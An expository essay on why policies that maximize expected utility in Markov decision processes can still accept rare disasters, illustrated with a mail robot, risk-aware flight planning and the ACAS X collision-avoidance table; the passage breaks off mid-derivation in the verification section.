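# Why Policies That Maximize Expected Utility Can Still Reach Rare Disasters

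## What an optimal policy promises and what it leaves open

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The decision maker assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add the products, and then choose the option with the largest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to whatever ends one has. Planning software for robots, aircraft and investments often uses the same kind of calculation.

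A policy can have the highest expected utility and still carry a known chance of a collision, a bankruptcy or a death. This can happen without any error in the arithmetic, because a small probability of ruin may lower the expected utility only slightly, and small gains that come nearly every time can outweigh it. Whether accepting that chance is a mistake, and whose, depends on details that the word "optimal" does not specify.

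### States, actions and policies

The usual model for repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Puterman and Chan (2022) describe in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the decision maker observes the state of the system and chooses one of the actions available in that state. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the decision maker receives a reward, with costs counted as negative rewards.

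A policy is a rule that says which action to take in every state the decision maker can meet, including states nobody hopes to see, so a policy for a delivery robot covers what to do at the bottom of a flight of stairs. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called a policy optimal when it is "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion", which means somebody has to supply the criterion first. A globally optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy under the stated criterion and model, with no error left over from the search. In a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, such a policy always exists for the standard criterion. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on machine learning by trial and error, a single policy can be at least as good as all the others from every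 starting state.

Comparing all policies one by one is impractical for all but very small problems, because two actions in each of twenty states already give more than a million policies. Bellman's alternative, dynamic programming, works backward. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy from the state it led to. So the planner first computes the value of the last states, then of the states one step earlier, and so on. In each state, it picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and average value of the states that may follow. When it reaches the starting state, it has found the best policy without listing the others.

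Bellman acknowledged that valuing a policy by its average return is a choice. When chance is involved, one policy can produce many different returns, so it is generally meaningless to speak of maximizing the return, and "we must agree" to value a policy by some average. One of his examples has two gold mines and one machine. Each time the machine is used, it either digs out a fixed fraction of the gold left in a mine or breaks permanently. The policy that maximizes the expected amount of gold compares the two mines at each stage, weighing the gold expected from the next use against the chance of losing the machine, and it never rests the machine. If each use had a 90% chance of going well, the machine would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten uses and would be certain to break eventually. The policy is still optimal by Bellman's criterion, because resting the machine would produce no gold.

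### A robot and a staircase

Suppose a robot carries mail between two rooms. The short route takes 10 minutes and passes a staircase, where the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling; a fall costs a further 1,000 minutes of rescue and repair. The long route takes 12 minutes and has no stairs. The expected costs are:

- short route: 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 11 minutes
- long route: 12 minutes

The optimal policy takes the short route. With only two options to compare, nobody can blame the search.

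This choice saves two minutes on 999 trips out of 1,000 and loses 998 minutes on the remaining one, for an average gain of one minute a trip. But the robot makes the trip many times. If the trips are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 of them without a fall is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A robot that follows the policy with the highest expected utility therefore has about a 63% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 trips, even though the chance on any single trip is only 0.1%.

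The measure is also reasonable. Over those 1,000 trips, the short route does worse than the long one only if the robot falls at least three times, which has a probability of about 8%. An owner who cares only about time should want this policy despite the risk of falls.

The robot switches to the long route when the penalty for a fall exceeds 2,000 minutes, since 10 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 12. It takes the short route on every trip if the penalty is 1,999 minutes and never takes it if the penalty is 2,001. With the penalty back at 1,000 minutes, the robot also switches to the long route if the chance of a fall exceeds 0.002.

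In a larger building, the planner would store the figure 11 for this stretch and use it to value the corridors that lead there. It would then make no distinction between a stretch that always takes 11 minutes and one that takes 10 but rarely ends in a fall. Puterman and Chan point out that the algorithms in their book avoid calculating the distribution of rewards. This saves a great deal of work, but anyone who wants to know how often an optimal policy ends in a fall has to calculate that separately.

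Some textbook robots take bigger risks than this one. In *One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, a robot chooses between a short way with a 20% chance of an accident and a long way with a 1% chance. It can also wear pads, which add weight and make an accident less severe but no less likely. On a utility scale from 0 to 100, the short way has an expected utility of 83 with pads and 80.6 without, and the long way has 74.55 with pads and 79.2 without. The optimal policy is therefore to wear the pads and take the short way, despite the 20% chance of an accident.

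### Expected return and expected utility

The mail robot's planner minimized expected minutes, which is the same as maximizing expected return, the probability-weighted average of total reward, when each minute counts as a negative reward. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities someone has assigned to outcomes, and it is equivalent to expected return only if utility increases linearly with reward. Puterman and Chan give the example of choosing between a sure $100 and a coin flip for $200 or nothing. A risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average, is indifferent. A person whose utility is the square root of the money takes the sure $100, because it has a utility of 10 and the coin flip has an average utility of about 7.1. They add that most of the literature on MDPs covers the risk-neutral case and uses rewards in place of utilities.

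The difference is clearer with larger stakes. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, compare a sure $4.5 million with an even chance of $10 million or nothing. A planner that maximizes expected reward gambles, because the average is $5 million, but many people would take the sure sum. For a person with a suitable concave utility function, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, they calculate an expected utility of −0.525 for the gamble and −0.260 for the sure sum. If that person let the first planner decide, they would have a 50% chance of getting nothing and being extremely unhappy with the decision.

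Many complaints about "expected utility" are really complaints about expected return. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls the maximization of expected return "inadequate for risk-sensitive applications". Minimizing expected cumulative cost is "inappropriate for high-stake planning problems", according to Hou (2015), in *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion*. Patton, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *RAPTOR*, warn that planners which optimize expected cumulative reward can underrepresent catastrophes of low probability. All of this leaves expected utility untouched. Patton and colleagues' own remedy is a form of exponential utility. Hou's is to maximize the probability that total cost stays within a limit, which is the same as maximizing expected utility with a utility of 1 inside the limit and 0 outside it. (For the mail robot, a limit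 of 12 minutes favors the long route and a limit of 11 favors the short one, so a great deal hangs on the limit.)

The word "underrepresent" is also somewhat questionable. In the robot's sum, the fall contributes one minute out of eleven, which is exactly what its stated penalty and probability imply. Anyone who thinks that is too little must disagree with the penalty or the probability.

### Three explanations of a fall

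Suppose, then, that the robot lies broken at the bottom of the stairs, and that its policy was optimal.

The objective may set the penalty for a fall too low. A thousand minutes may cover the repairs but not the harm to a person standing below. If the owner would rather lose 3,000 minutes than suffer one fall, the short route should have counted as 13 minutes, and the robot should have gone round. A penalty that is right for the airline can also be far too low for the passengers. Poole and Mackworth remark that one may hope airplane engineers work to minimize accidents, but that the utility in such decisions is often the company's profit, with accidents "simply costs taken into account". Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, can shrink a penalty too. At a discount of 5% per step, a loss of 1,000 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 6.

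The model can also be wrong even when the designer has set the right penalty for a fall. If new floor polish has raised the chance of a fall to 0.003, the short route's expected cost is again 13, but the planner, still using 0.001, calculates 11. If the designer left the stairs out of the model altogether, the planner calculates 10, and changing the penalty makes no difference because the model has no state for a fallen robot. Sutton and Barto name accurate knowledge of the environment among three assumptions behind exact solutions that are "rarely true in practice". Another is enough computing power, and when that assumption fails, the policy is not optimal. They note that learning programs can neglect states they seldom meet because errors there barely lower average performance; a strong backgammon program may play very badly in positions that never come up against experts. Such neglect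 does cause accidents, but it is a flaw in the search for a policy, and a globally optimal policy is free of it by definition.

The penalty and probability assigned to a fall may also both have been right, and the owner may have accepted the risk. In that case, the fall is one of the outcomes counted in the 63%, and the owner, fully informed, would send the next robot the same way.

The disaster looks the same in all three situations, but they differ in what would have changed the decision: a larger penalty, a better model, or nothing. The right fix depends on which one applies. Raising the penalty for falls won't help a planner whose map has no stairs, and better statistics won't correct a penalty that the owner set wrong. The cases that follow, from airline connections to language models, are sorted by these three explanations: the disaster was penalized too lightly, modeled wrongly, or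 knowingly accepted. Some cases fit more than one.

### Lowering the utility of the disaster

Where the problem is how a disaster is valued, defenders of expected utility reply that a policy accepts the disaster too readily because someone gave it too high a utility. If that utility is lowered far enough, the same theory recommends the safe route. Utility can reflect injury, disgrace, or anything else the decision maker cares about, as well as minutes and money. Poole and Mackworth assign 100 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then value any outcome in between by finding the lottery over those two that seems equally good to the decision maker. A padded fall on the short way scores 35 if the decision maker finds it as good as a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. Since these utilities come from choices among gambles, they already include an attitude to risk.

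I think this answer is sufficient for the mail robot, since the falls stop once the owner names a figure above 2,000. It has limits elsewhere. Calling the disaster infinitely bad, for instance, doesn't ensure that the planner plays safe. In Poole and Mackworth's building even the long way has a 1% chance of an accident, so both ways would have an expected utility of minus infinity and the planner would have no reason to prefer the safer one. Liu and Koenig show that expected utility can be infinite even when every outcome has a finite utility. Their agent repeats an action until it reaches a goal, with a one-half chance of success at each attempt. It can use an action that costs 1 per attempt or one that costs 2, and the first is plainly better. But if each extra unit of cost doubles the harm, then with the first action the harm of a long run of attempts grows as fast as its probability shrinks.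 Every possible number of attempts contributes −1 to the expected utility, so the sum falls without limit. The second action also has an expected utility of minus infinity, so by the formal definition both policies are optimal.

There are also preferences that no set of prices can fit. The best known come from the Allais paradox, which in its usual numbers offers two choices. In one, a person can have a decent prize for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of the decent prize, a 10% chance of a splendid one and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, the options are an 11% chance of the decent prize and a 10% chance of the splendid one. Plenty of reasonable people take the certain prize in one case and the shot at the splendid prize in the other. Writing u for utility, the preference for certainty requires

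0.11 × u(decent) > 0.10 × u(splendid) + 0.01 × u(nothing),

and the preference for the 10% shot requires the opposite inequality. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book of that name, lists the possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes again in a way that makes them consistent. Buchak rejects the theory and builds an alternative. To describe the outcomes again is to lower a utility once more, on the ground that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain prize is worse than plain nothing. That does save the theory. The cost is that a defender who may redescribe outcomes without restraint can make almost any choice look consistent, and the argument then has to move to the axioms behind the theory.

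The designer of an MDP usually writes down a reward for each step. If the disaster is a single event, like a fall, the designer can easily make its reward more negative. It is much harder to make the planner averse to a bad total, as when a string of small delays makes a traveler miss the last flight of the day. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that rewards which depend only on the current step cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions of total reward, whether exponential, isoelastic or quadratic. Under such a function, losing another minute lowers utility more if the robot has already lost many, but a step-by-step reward contains no record of the minutes already lost. The designer can add the running total to the state, which multiplies the number of states, or write a different planner that works on the utility of the total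 directly.

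## Choosing connecting flights: the fastest route on average against the reliable one

A traveler in Shreveport, Louisiana, has to get to an important meeting in Puerto Rico. One route averages 12 hours 21 minutes but has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. Another takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability. *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) obtained both options from historical flight data. A standard planner would return the first option because it ranks policies only by average travel time, whereas the paper's planner uses the whole distribution of total travel time.

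### The airline network as a decision process

Each state in the model is an airport and the departure time of a flight from it. The traveler can board that flight or wait. The network has 124,791 combinations of state and action, and each trip is measured by the time from the scheduled departure of the first flight to the final arrival. If the traveler misses a connection, the airline issues a new ticket for any route to the same destination. A policy therefore specifies both an itinerary and what to do if the plan fails, for example when the traveler is in Dallas at nine in the evening and the connecting flight has left.

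The probabilities come from US on-time statistics for February 2011. Airlines often hide a flight's poor record by slightly changing its departure time and number, sometimes every week, so Moldovan and Abbeel grouped flights between the same two airports that left within 15 minutes of each other. They dropped groups with fewer than seven recorded flights.

A setting called δ (delta) controls how cautious the planner is, from 1 (ignores risk) to 0 (considers only the worst case). The planner produced four plans for this trip. All times are local, and the durations are not corrected for the two-hour time difference between the airports.

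| δ | Plan if every flight is on time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | Shreveport 15:45, Dallas, Orlando, Puerto Rico 02:46 | 11:01 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Shreveport 10:46, Atlanta, Newark, Puerto Rico 23:00 | 12:14 |
| 0.2 | Shreveport 12:35, Dallas, Orlando, Puerto Rico 02:46 | 14:11 |
| 0 to 0.1 | Shreveport 12:35, Dallas, New Orleans, New York, Puerto Rico 04:20 | 15:45 |

At δ = 0.2, the traveler takes the same flights out of Dallas and Orlando as the risk-neutral traveler, but leaves home three hours earlier and has nearly five hours in Dallas instead of 1 hour 40 minutes. The most cautious plan has four flights instead of three, even though an extra connection adds another chance to miss a flight. This is probably because a traveler who misses the 14:25 from Dallas to New Orleans can still catch the 18:25 to Orlando.

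When flights run on schedule, the safest plan takes 4 hours 44 minutes longer than the fastest. Someone with a free day after landing may well prefer the fast plan. Someone with a meeting at nine in the morning probably wouldn't, because the fast plan has an 8% chance of landing in the afternoon, while the safe one lands before seven in 99% of cases. A planner that minimizes average hours counts the 22-hour trip as about ten wasted hours and adds no penalty for the missed meeting.

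Those percentages hold within the model. Its states contain an airport and a time but no weather, so a storm that delays the first flight doesn't change the odds for the next one. Also, a group of seven recorded flights provides very little information about a delay that happens once in a hundred flights.

Moldovan and Abbeel repeated the exercise for 500 random pairs of airports at 15 levels of δ. Most pairs had a range of distinct plans, but some had only one or two. Of 200 pairs they examined, 72 had just two plans, and in 41 of those, one of the airports had only one or two flights a day. Airlines also have a reason to leave enough time between flights, since they have to rebook passengers who miss a connection, and this makes the fastest route safer than it might otherwise be.

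### A trip made once

The usual defense of averages is the law of large numbers. Over many independent runs, the average result comes close to the expected value. This helps a mail robot that makes a thousand trips, but not a traveler who flies once. If the bad trips take 22 hours, the others average about eleven and a half, so the traveler's one trip will probably not be close to the average of 12 hours 21 minutes. Moldovan and Abbeel's other examples are saving for retirement, which takes too long to repeat, and skydiving, which a person may not survive to repeat.

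Moldovan's thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that expected return is not appropriate for a one-off choice "because the law of large numbers does not apply". This overlooks that people make many one-off choices, and that small independent gambles over different things average out much as repetitions of one gamble do. Whether good results elsewhere can make up for a bad one matters more than whether the choice is repeated.

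Repeating a choice many times doesn't always make the average a sufficient guide. *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives the example of an agent that chooses a lottery every month to supply its food. Unused food spoils within thirty days, so a surplus in May doesn't help the agent through an empty June, and it has good reason to care about how much each month's result can vary. A missed meeting is more like the empty month than like a lost hour, because time saved on other trips doesn't make up for it.

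### Other ways to rank the plans

Moldovan and Abbeel compare their objective with several older ones, using the mail robot to show how they differ. The robot's short route takes 10 minutes but has a 0.001 chance of a fall that adds another 1,000 minutes. Its long route always takes 12 minutes.

Minimax planning picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Dynamic programming can find this policy efficiently, but minimax planning ignores probabilities. The robot's worst case is 1,010 minutes on the short route and 12 on the long one, so a minimax planner would send it the long way even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

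Mean-variance planning minimizes the average cost plus a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. With rewards instead of costs, it maximizes the mean minus that multiple of the variance. This is the classical way to balance risk and return in an investment portfolio. The short route has a variance of 999, so any multiple above about 0.001 makes the robot take the long route.

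Penalizing variance discourages unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a decision maker who has done unexpectedly well may seek losses to bring the total back toward its mean. In one of their examples, a coin flip pays 0 or 1, and the decision maker can then collect another 1 or decline it. Always collecting gives a total of 1 or 2, while collecting only after a losing flip gives exactly 1 every time. A planner that must keep the variance at zero therefore declines the extra 1 whenever it wins the flip.

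Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found any. Their proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a process that has a one-half chance of stopping at once with a total of 0. Otherwise it passes through one state for each number, where the planner either gains or loses that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, as in 3 + 5 − 8. A method that could always find a zero-variance policy quickly, when one exists, would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

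They do give exact methods that work when the rewards are small whole numbers. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still says that the general problem, where rewards add up over a fixed number of steps, lacks an efficient approach.

The percentile criterion, known in finance as value at risk, picks the policy with the smallest loss at a chosen percentile, such as the 99th. Amazon sets targets for its internal services at the 99.9th percentile so that nearly all customers, not just the majority, have a good experience. The criterion ignores how large the losses are beyond the chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, the robot's short route scores 10 minutes and wins, because only 0.1% of trips end in a fall. If a fall were a hundred times worse, the score would still be 10 minutes, but conditional value at risk, which averages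 the losses beyond the percentile, would rise.

Moldovan and Abbeel also call percentile planning NP-hard in general, although the proof they cite is for processes whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, treat the case with known probabilities. In one of their examples, congestion in Singapore may delay a traveler from Copenhagen to Kyoto by an hour, and the question is whether any plan keeps the trip to no more than 15 hours with a probability above 0.9. They prove that such questions are EXP-complete in general, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the process can never return to an earlier state, the questions are PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The difficulty again comes from the running total, which the planner has to add to the state.

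These results describe the worst case, though, and the airline problem is much easier. Its states already include the time, so once the traveler has fixed the first flight and the planner counts the days, the state determines how long the trip has lasted. Ordinary dynamic programming could then maximize the chance of arriving within 16 hours. More generally, Haase and Kiefer point out that the amount of computation grows with the size of the limit, so it stays manageable when the limit is a small number, such as the minutes in a day. The case for a different objective is stronger when the limited quantity takes large or finely divided values, or when the traveler also cares how late they arrive after missing the limit.

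The remaining alternative, exponential utility, assigns a total cost J the utility −e^(J/θ), where e is about 2.718 and θ (theta) is an amount of time the user chooses. Each additional θ minutes multiplies the harm by e. The robot takes the long route if θ is below about 795 minutes. Unlike the percentile criterion, exponential utility takes every outcome into account, and a planner can optimize it efficiently. But a traveler who wants to be 99% sure of arriving on time has no obvious way to choose θ, and Moldovan and Abbeel note that earlier methods based on exponential utility gave no guarantee about the probability of failure.

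### Why exponential utility is easy to plan with

Howard and Matheson worked out how to use exponential utility in Markov decision processes in 1972. Koenig and Simmons brought their method to planning in artificial intelligence. They suspected that researchers in that field thought it was enough to replace each cost with its utility, without changing the planner.

A table with one action per state can't always hold the optimal policy, because the best action in a state can depend on how much has already been spent. For example, suppose a person's utility for a total cost c is −√c, and they can either pay 0.48 for certain or take an even chance of paying 0.10 or 1.00. They prefer the gamble if they have already spent 0.10, but the certain cost if they have already spent 1.00.

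With exponential utility the past drops out. The harm of a whole trip is e^(past/θ) × e^(future/θ), and the first factor is the same for every action still available, so it can't change their order. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. A planner can therefore work backward as usual, but it multiplies where a standard planner adds:

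W(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × e^(c/θ) × W(s′)

Here W(s) is the smallest expected harm from state s onward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and c is the cost of that step. W equals 1 at the destination. The method uses multiplication to get around Skalse and Abate's result that step-by-step rewards cannot express an exponential utility of the total.

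Oddly, a traveler with this utility is exactly as wary of a one-hour gamble after twenty hours of delays as before leaving home. Koenig and Simmons describe an extremely cautious agent as "scared". Such caution can give both good and bad policies an expected utility of minus infinity, so the planner can't tell them apart. Liu and Koenig found the same problem with repeated attempts.

### From a probability bound to an objective

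Moldovan and Abbeel keep the efficient calculation but let the user set a probability of failure, δ, in place of θ. Suppose the traveler wants a limit c that the total cost J reaches with a probability of at most δ. For any positive θ,

P(J ≥ c) = P(e^(J/θ) ≥ e^(c/θ)) ≤ E[e^(J/θ)] / e^(c/θ).

The equality holds because a larger J always means a larger exponential. The inequality is Markov's: if a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. (If the people in a town own $1 million on average, no more than a tenth of them can own $10 million.) Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for c gives

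c = θ log E[e^(J/θ)] − θ log δ.

Every positive θ gives a valid limit, so the best choice is the one that makes the limit smallest:

C^δ[J] = the infimum over θ > 0 of (θ log E[e^(J/θ)] − θ log δ).

This is called the Chernoff functional because it appears in proofs of Chernoff bounds, a standard family of probability bounds. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest value of this functional, which guarantees that the total cost will reach C^δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee has the same form as the one in the flight example, which was less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability.

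Lowering δ from 1 to 0 moves the plan from minimizing the average cost to minimizing the worst-case cost. At δ = 1, the term with log δ vanishes and the limit is smallest as θ grows without bound. The exponential is then almost a straight line over the possible costs, so the limit becomes the ordinary average. As δ approaches 0, the term −θ log δ adds more to the limit when θ is large, so the best θ shrinks toward zero. The worst outcome then dominates the average of the exponentials, and the limit becomes the minimax cost.

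When costs are normally distributed, the functional equals the mean plus √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations. At δ = 0.01 this is about 3.03 standard deviations above the mean. A true 99% limit needs only 2.33, so the planner is more cautious than the user asked it to be.

When disasters are rare, the Chernoff value can be far above the actual percentile. The robot's short route takes 10 minutes on 99.9% of trips, so its 99th percentile is 10 minutes, but its Chernoff value at δ = 0.01 is about 758 minutes. This makes the Chernoff value useless as an estimate of the 99th percentile. However, the value is so high because it includes the risk of a fall, which has no effect on the percentile criterion at the same level. The planner therefore chooses the long route for any δ below about 0.9996. The chosen δ is only an upper limit on the chance that a trip takes longer than the Chernoff value, and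 the real chance may be far lower.

The principle of optimality doesn't hold for the Chernoff functional itself, so the planner can't simply work backward. For a fixed θ, however, finding the best policy is the exponential-utility problem, which the planner can solve. The planner must also find the best θ, and the objective may have many local minima as a function of θ. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm first solves the average and worst-case problems. It then tries θ = 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, until the results are close to those two solutions. Next, it repeatedly tests a new θ next to the best one so far and stops when the improvement is smaller than the chosen precision. Moldovan and Abbeel prove a limit on how fast the function can change, so the number of trials grows only in proportion to one over the precision. On average, the whole search took about ten times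 as long as ordinary planning.

### A grid where the worst case is no guide

Another test of the planner uses a small grid where the right behavior is easy to judge. The agent has 35 moves and can choose among eight directions for each. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. The reward is 35 for entering the goal, −35 for entering a trap, and −1 for any other move.

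With δ between 0.75 and 1, the agent takes a short path close to the traps. As δ falls, it switches to longer, safer paths, and the last change comes only between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The planner solved 97 exponential-utility problems to cover 14 levels of δ.

At δ = 0, the most risk-averse setting, the agent moves at random and has no protection against traps. Whatever it tries, some sequence of slips leads to a trap, and minimax planning treats that sequence the same whether its probability is 0.01 or 10⁻²⁰. Every action therefore has the same worst case, so minimax gives no basis for choosing between them. In the flight problem, this setting did no harm because the minimax plan was the same as the plan for δ = 0.1.

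### Whether the fault lies with expected utility

Moldovan and Abbeel point out that every policy their algorithm proposes is optimal for exponential utility with some value of θ, so someone who had chosen that θ at the start and maximized expected utility would have booked the same flights. The 22-hour trip, like the earlier complaints about expected return, is therefore not evidence against expected utility theory. It happened under an optimal policy because the penalty for long trips was set too low. The safe plan also accepts some risk, since up to 1% of its trips may take longer than the limit.

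No single utility function corresponds to a fixed δ, so the match with the theory is imperfect. The algorithm chooses θ again for every problem. If every flight and delay took twice as long, the best θ would double and the traveler would choose the same route. Someone with a fixed exponential utility might switch to a safer route, because the stakes had grown. A traveler who insists on δ = 0.01 for every trip therefore maximizes expected utility each time, but with a utility function that changes from trip to trip. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that utilities express stable preferences. But most passengers would find it much easier to state an acceptable chance of being late than to choose θ.

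### Later work on entropic risk

Recent research mostly uses the entropic risk measure, which for costs is θ log E[e^(J/θ)], the first term of the Chernoff functional. It ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does. It converts the expected utility back into minutes, giving the length of a guaranteed trip that a person with that utility would find as good as the risky one. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which adapts the measure to a method that plans by sampling possible futures, calls it the only risk measure that dynamic programming can break into steps.

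Apart from a change of sign, the Chernoff functional is the same as entropic value at risk, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prefer it to plain entropic risk, whose parameter is hard to interpret and whose ranking of policies depends on the units of reward.

In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe and colleagues prove that only finitely many policies are optimal as the parameter varies, and they give an algorithm that finds them to a chosen accuracy. The choice of parameter is then less important, because users can compare those policies directly on any measure they care about, such as the chance of a very bad total.

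They tested this on a shop that orders stock over ten periods, where the algorithm found 20 policies. The bad outcome was a total profit of no more than a quarter of the best achievable average. Marthe and colleagues report these chances of it, here per million runs:

- 111 for the policy with the best average
- 23 for the policy that minimizes a Chernoff bound on the chance
- 13 for the best of the 20 policies
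- 0.6 for the best policy that also keeps track of the profit so far

Exponential utility thus removed most of the risk, but a planner that remembers the running total could make the bad outcome another twenty times rarer. Marthe and colleagues also applied a risk criterion separately at every step. The bad outcome then occurred about 1,540 times per million, far more often than when risk was ignored, so being careful at each step doesn't guarantee a safe total.

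Discounting creates another difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) explains that effective risk aversion shrinks at the same rate as the weight on later rewards. With a discount of 5% per step, risk aversion halves about every 14 steps, so a planner that is cautious about the next few steps is nearly risk-neutral about the distant future. The best action in a given state can then change over time even if the environment doesn't. Su and colleagues show that designers can avoid this problem by replacing the discount with a model of the chance that the process ends. When the goal is to maximize average reward, the two approaches recommend the same policies, but for risk-averse objectives they can differ by any amount.

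Other researchers keep the discount and apply entropic risk recursively, from each step to the next. This allows one fixed rule, but the objective is different from the utility of the total. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about how much data a planner needs for this version when it doesn't know the probabilities. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assume a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) covers learning from a fixed set of past records. An airline planner has to learn from such records because it can't send a thousand passengers through Orlando to count how many miss the last connection.

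## Aircraft collision avoidance: an optimized policy checked for states that end in collision

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is software, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold level in the last minute before a possible collision with another aircraft. Its core is the optimal policy of a Markov decision process, stored as a table. Because the policy is a table, a team of computer scientists could check it state by state for advice that might lead to a near collision, and billions of entries failed the check.

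Regulators require an older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), on all large passenger and cargo aircraft. It uses hand-written rules to extend both flight paths in straight lines and alert the pilot if the aircraft will soon pass too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the main weakness of TCAS to fixed assumptions about what pilots will do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller who had contradicted it. If TCAS had recognized this and reversed its advice to the first pilot, the aircraft would have missed each other.

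### From two aircraft to a table

A state in the ACAS X model consists of the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are horizontally close, and the last advisory. The actions are to stay silent or issue a vertical advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The model assigns probabilities to how both aircraft may move and how the pilot may respond. The undesirable state is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

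Dynamic programming works backward from the moment of the potential collision, where being at the same altitude carries a very large penalty. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, but dynamic programming took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of expected penalties of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the software estimates the state once a second, looks up the expected penalty for every action, and picks the action with the lowest.

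Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For instance, when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert briefly. The pilot's own aircraft may drift above or below the other one, and an early alert could send it the wrong way.

### The price of an alert

The model assigns a small penalty to every advisory. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports example weights from Michael Castle, a systems engineer working for the FAA: −1 for a near collision, −0.01 for an alert, and +0.0001 for "clear of conflict". These illustrate the method and may not be the final values. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, points out that the published standard for the airliner version doesn't include the reward function.

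If we ignore the tiny reward for "clear of conflict", an alert with these weights raises the expected reward only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If an alert would cut that probability from 0.8% to zero, the optimal policy is not to alert. The software can still alert a second later if the danger grows, so waiting usually adds little risk. But at the last moment when an alert could help, the policy accepts any avoidable risk below the threshold, much as the mail robot's policy accepted the risk of the stairs.

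Removing the penalty for alerts would not solve this. Castle remarked that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be perfectly safe, but in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) warn that too many alerts make flights less efficient, send aircraft toward third parties, and lead pilots to stop complying. They make the same complaint about systems that plan for the worst possible maneuver. The two-aircraft model includes neither a third aircraft nor a pilot who ignores alerts after many false alarms. The alert penalty therefore partly accounts for collisions that the model leaves out, and lowering it could make the table look safer in the model while increasing the risk of collision in real flights.

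Unnecessary alerts are a problem with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that 51% of recorded US advisories involved aircraft intentionally flying 500 feet apart vertically, with the pilots keeping watch by eye.

In simulations, for every 1,000 near collisions that would occur with no system, there were about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall than TCAS. But it issued 38% more advisories on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not explicitly included such approaches in the model.

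### Checking 648 billion states

Simulations cover only a sample of encounters. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead defines a safe region for each advisory. This region contains the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision.

Take a descending aircraft that receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot must accelerate upward at a quarter of gravity or harder until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the pilot reacts at once, the lowest possible height after t seconds of acceleration is

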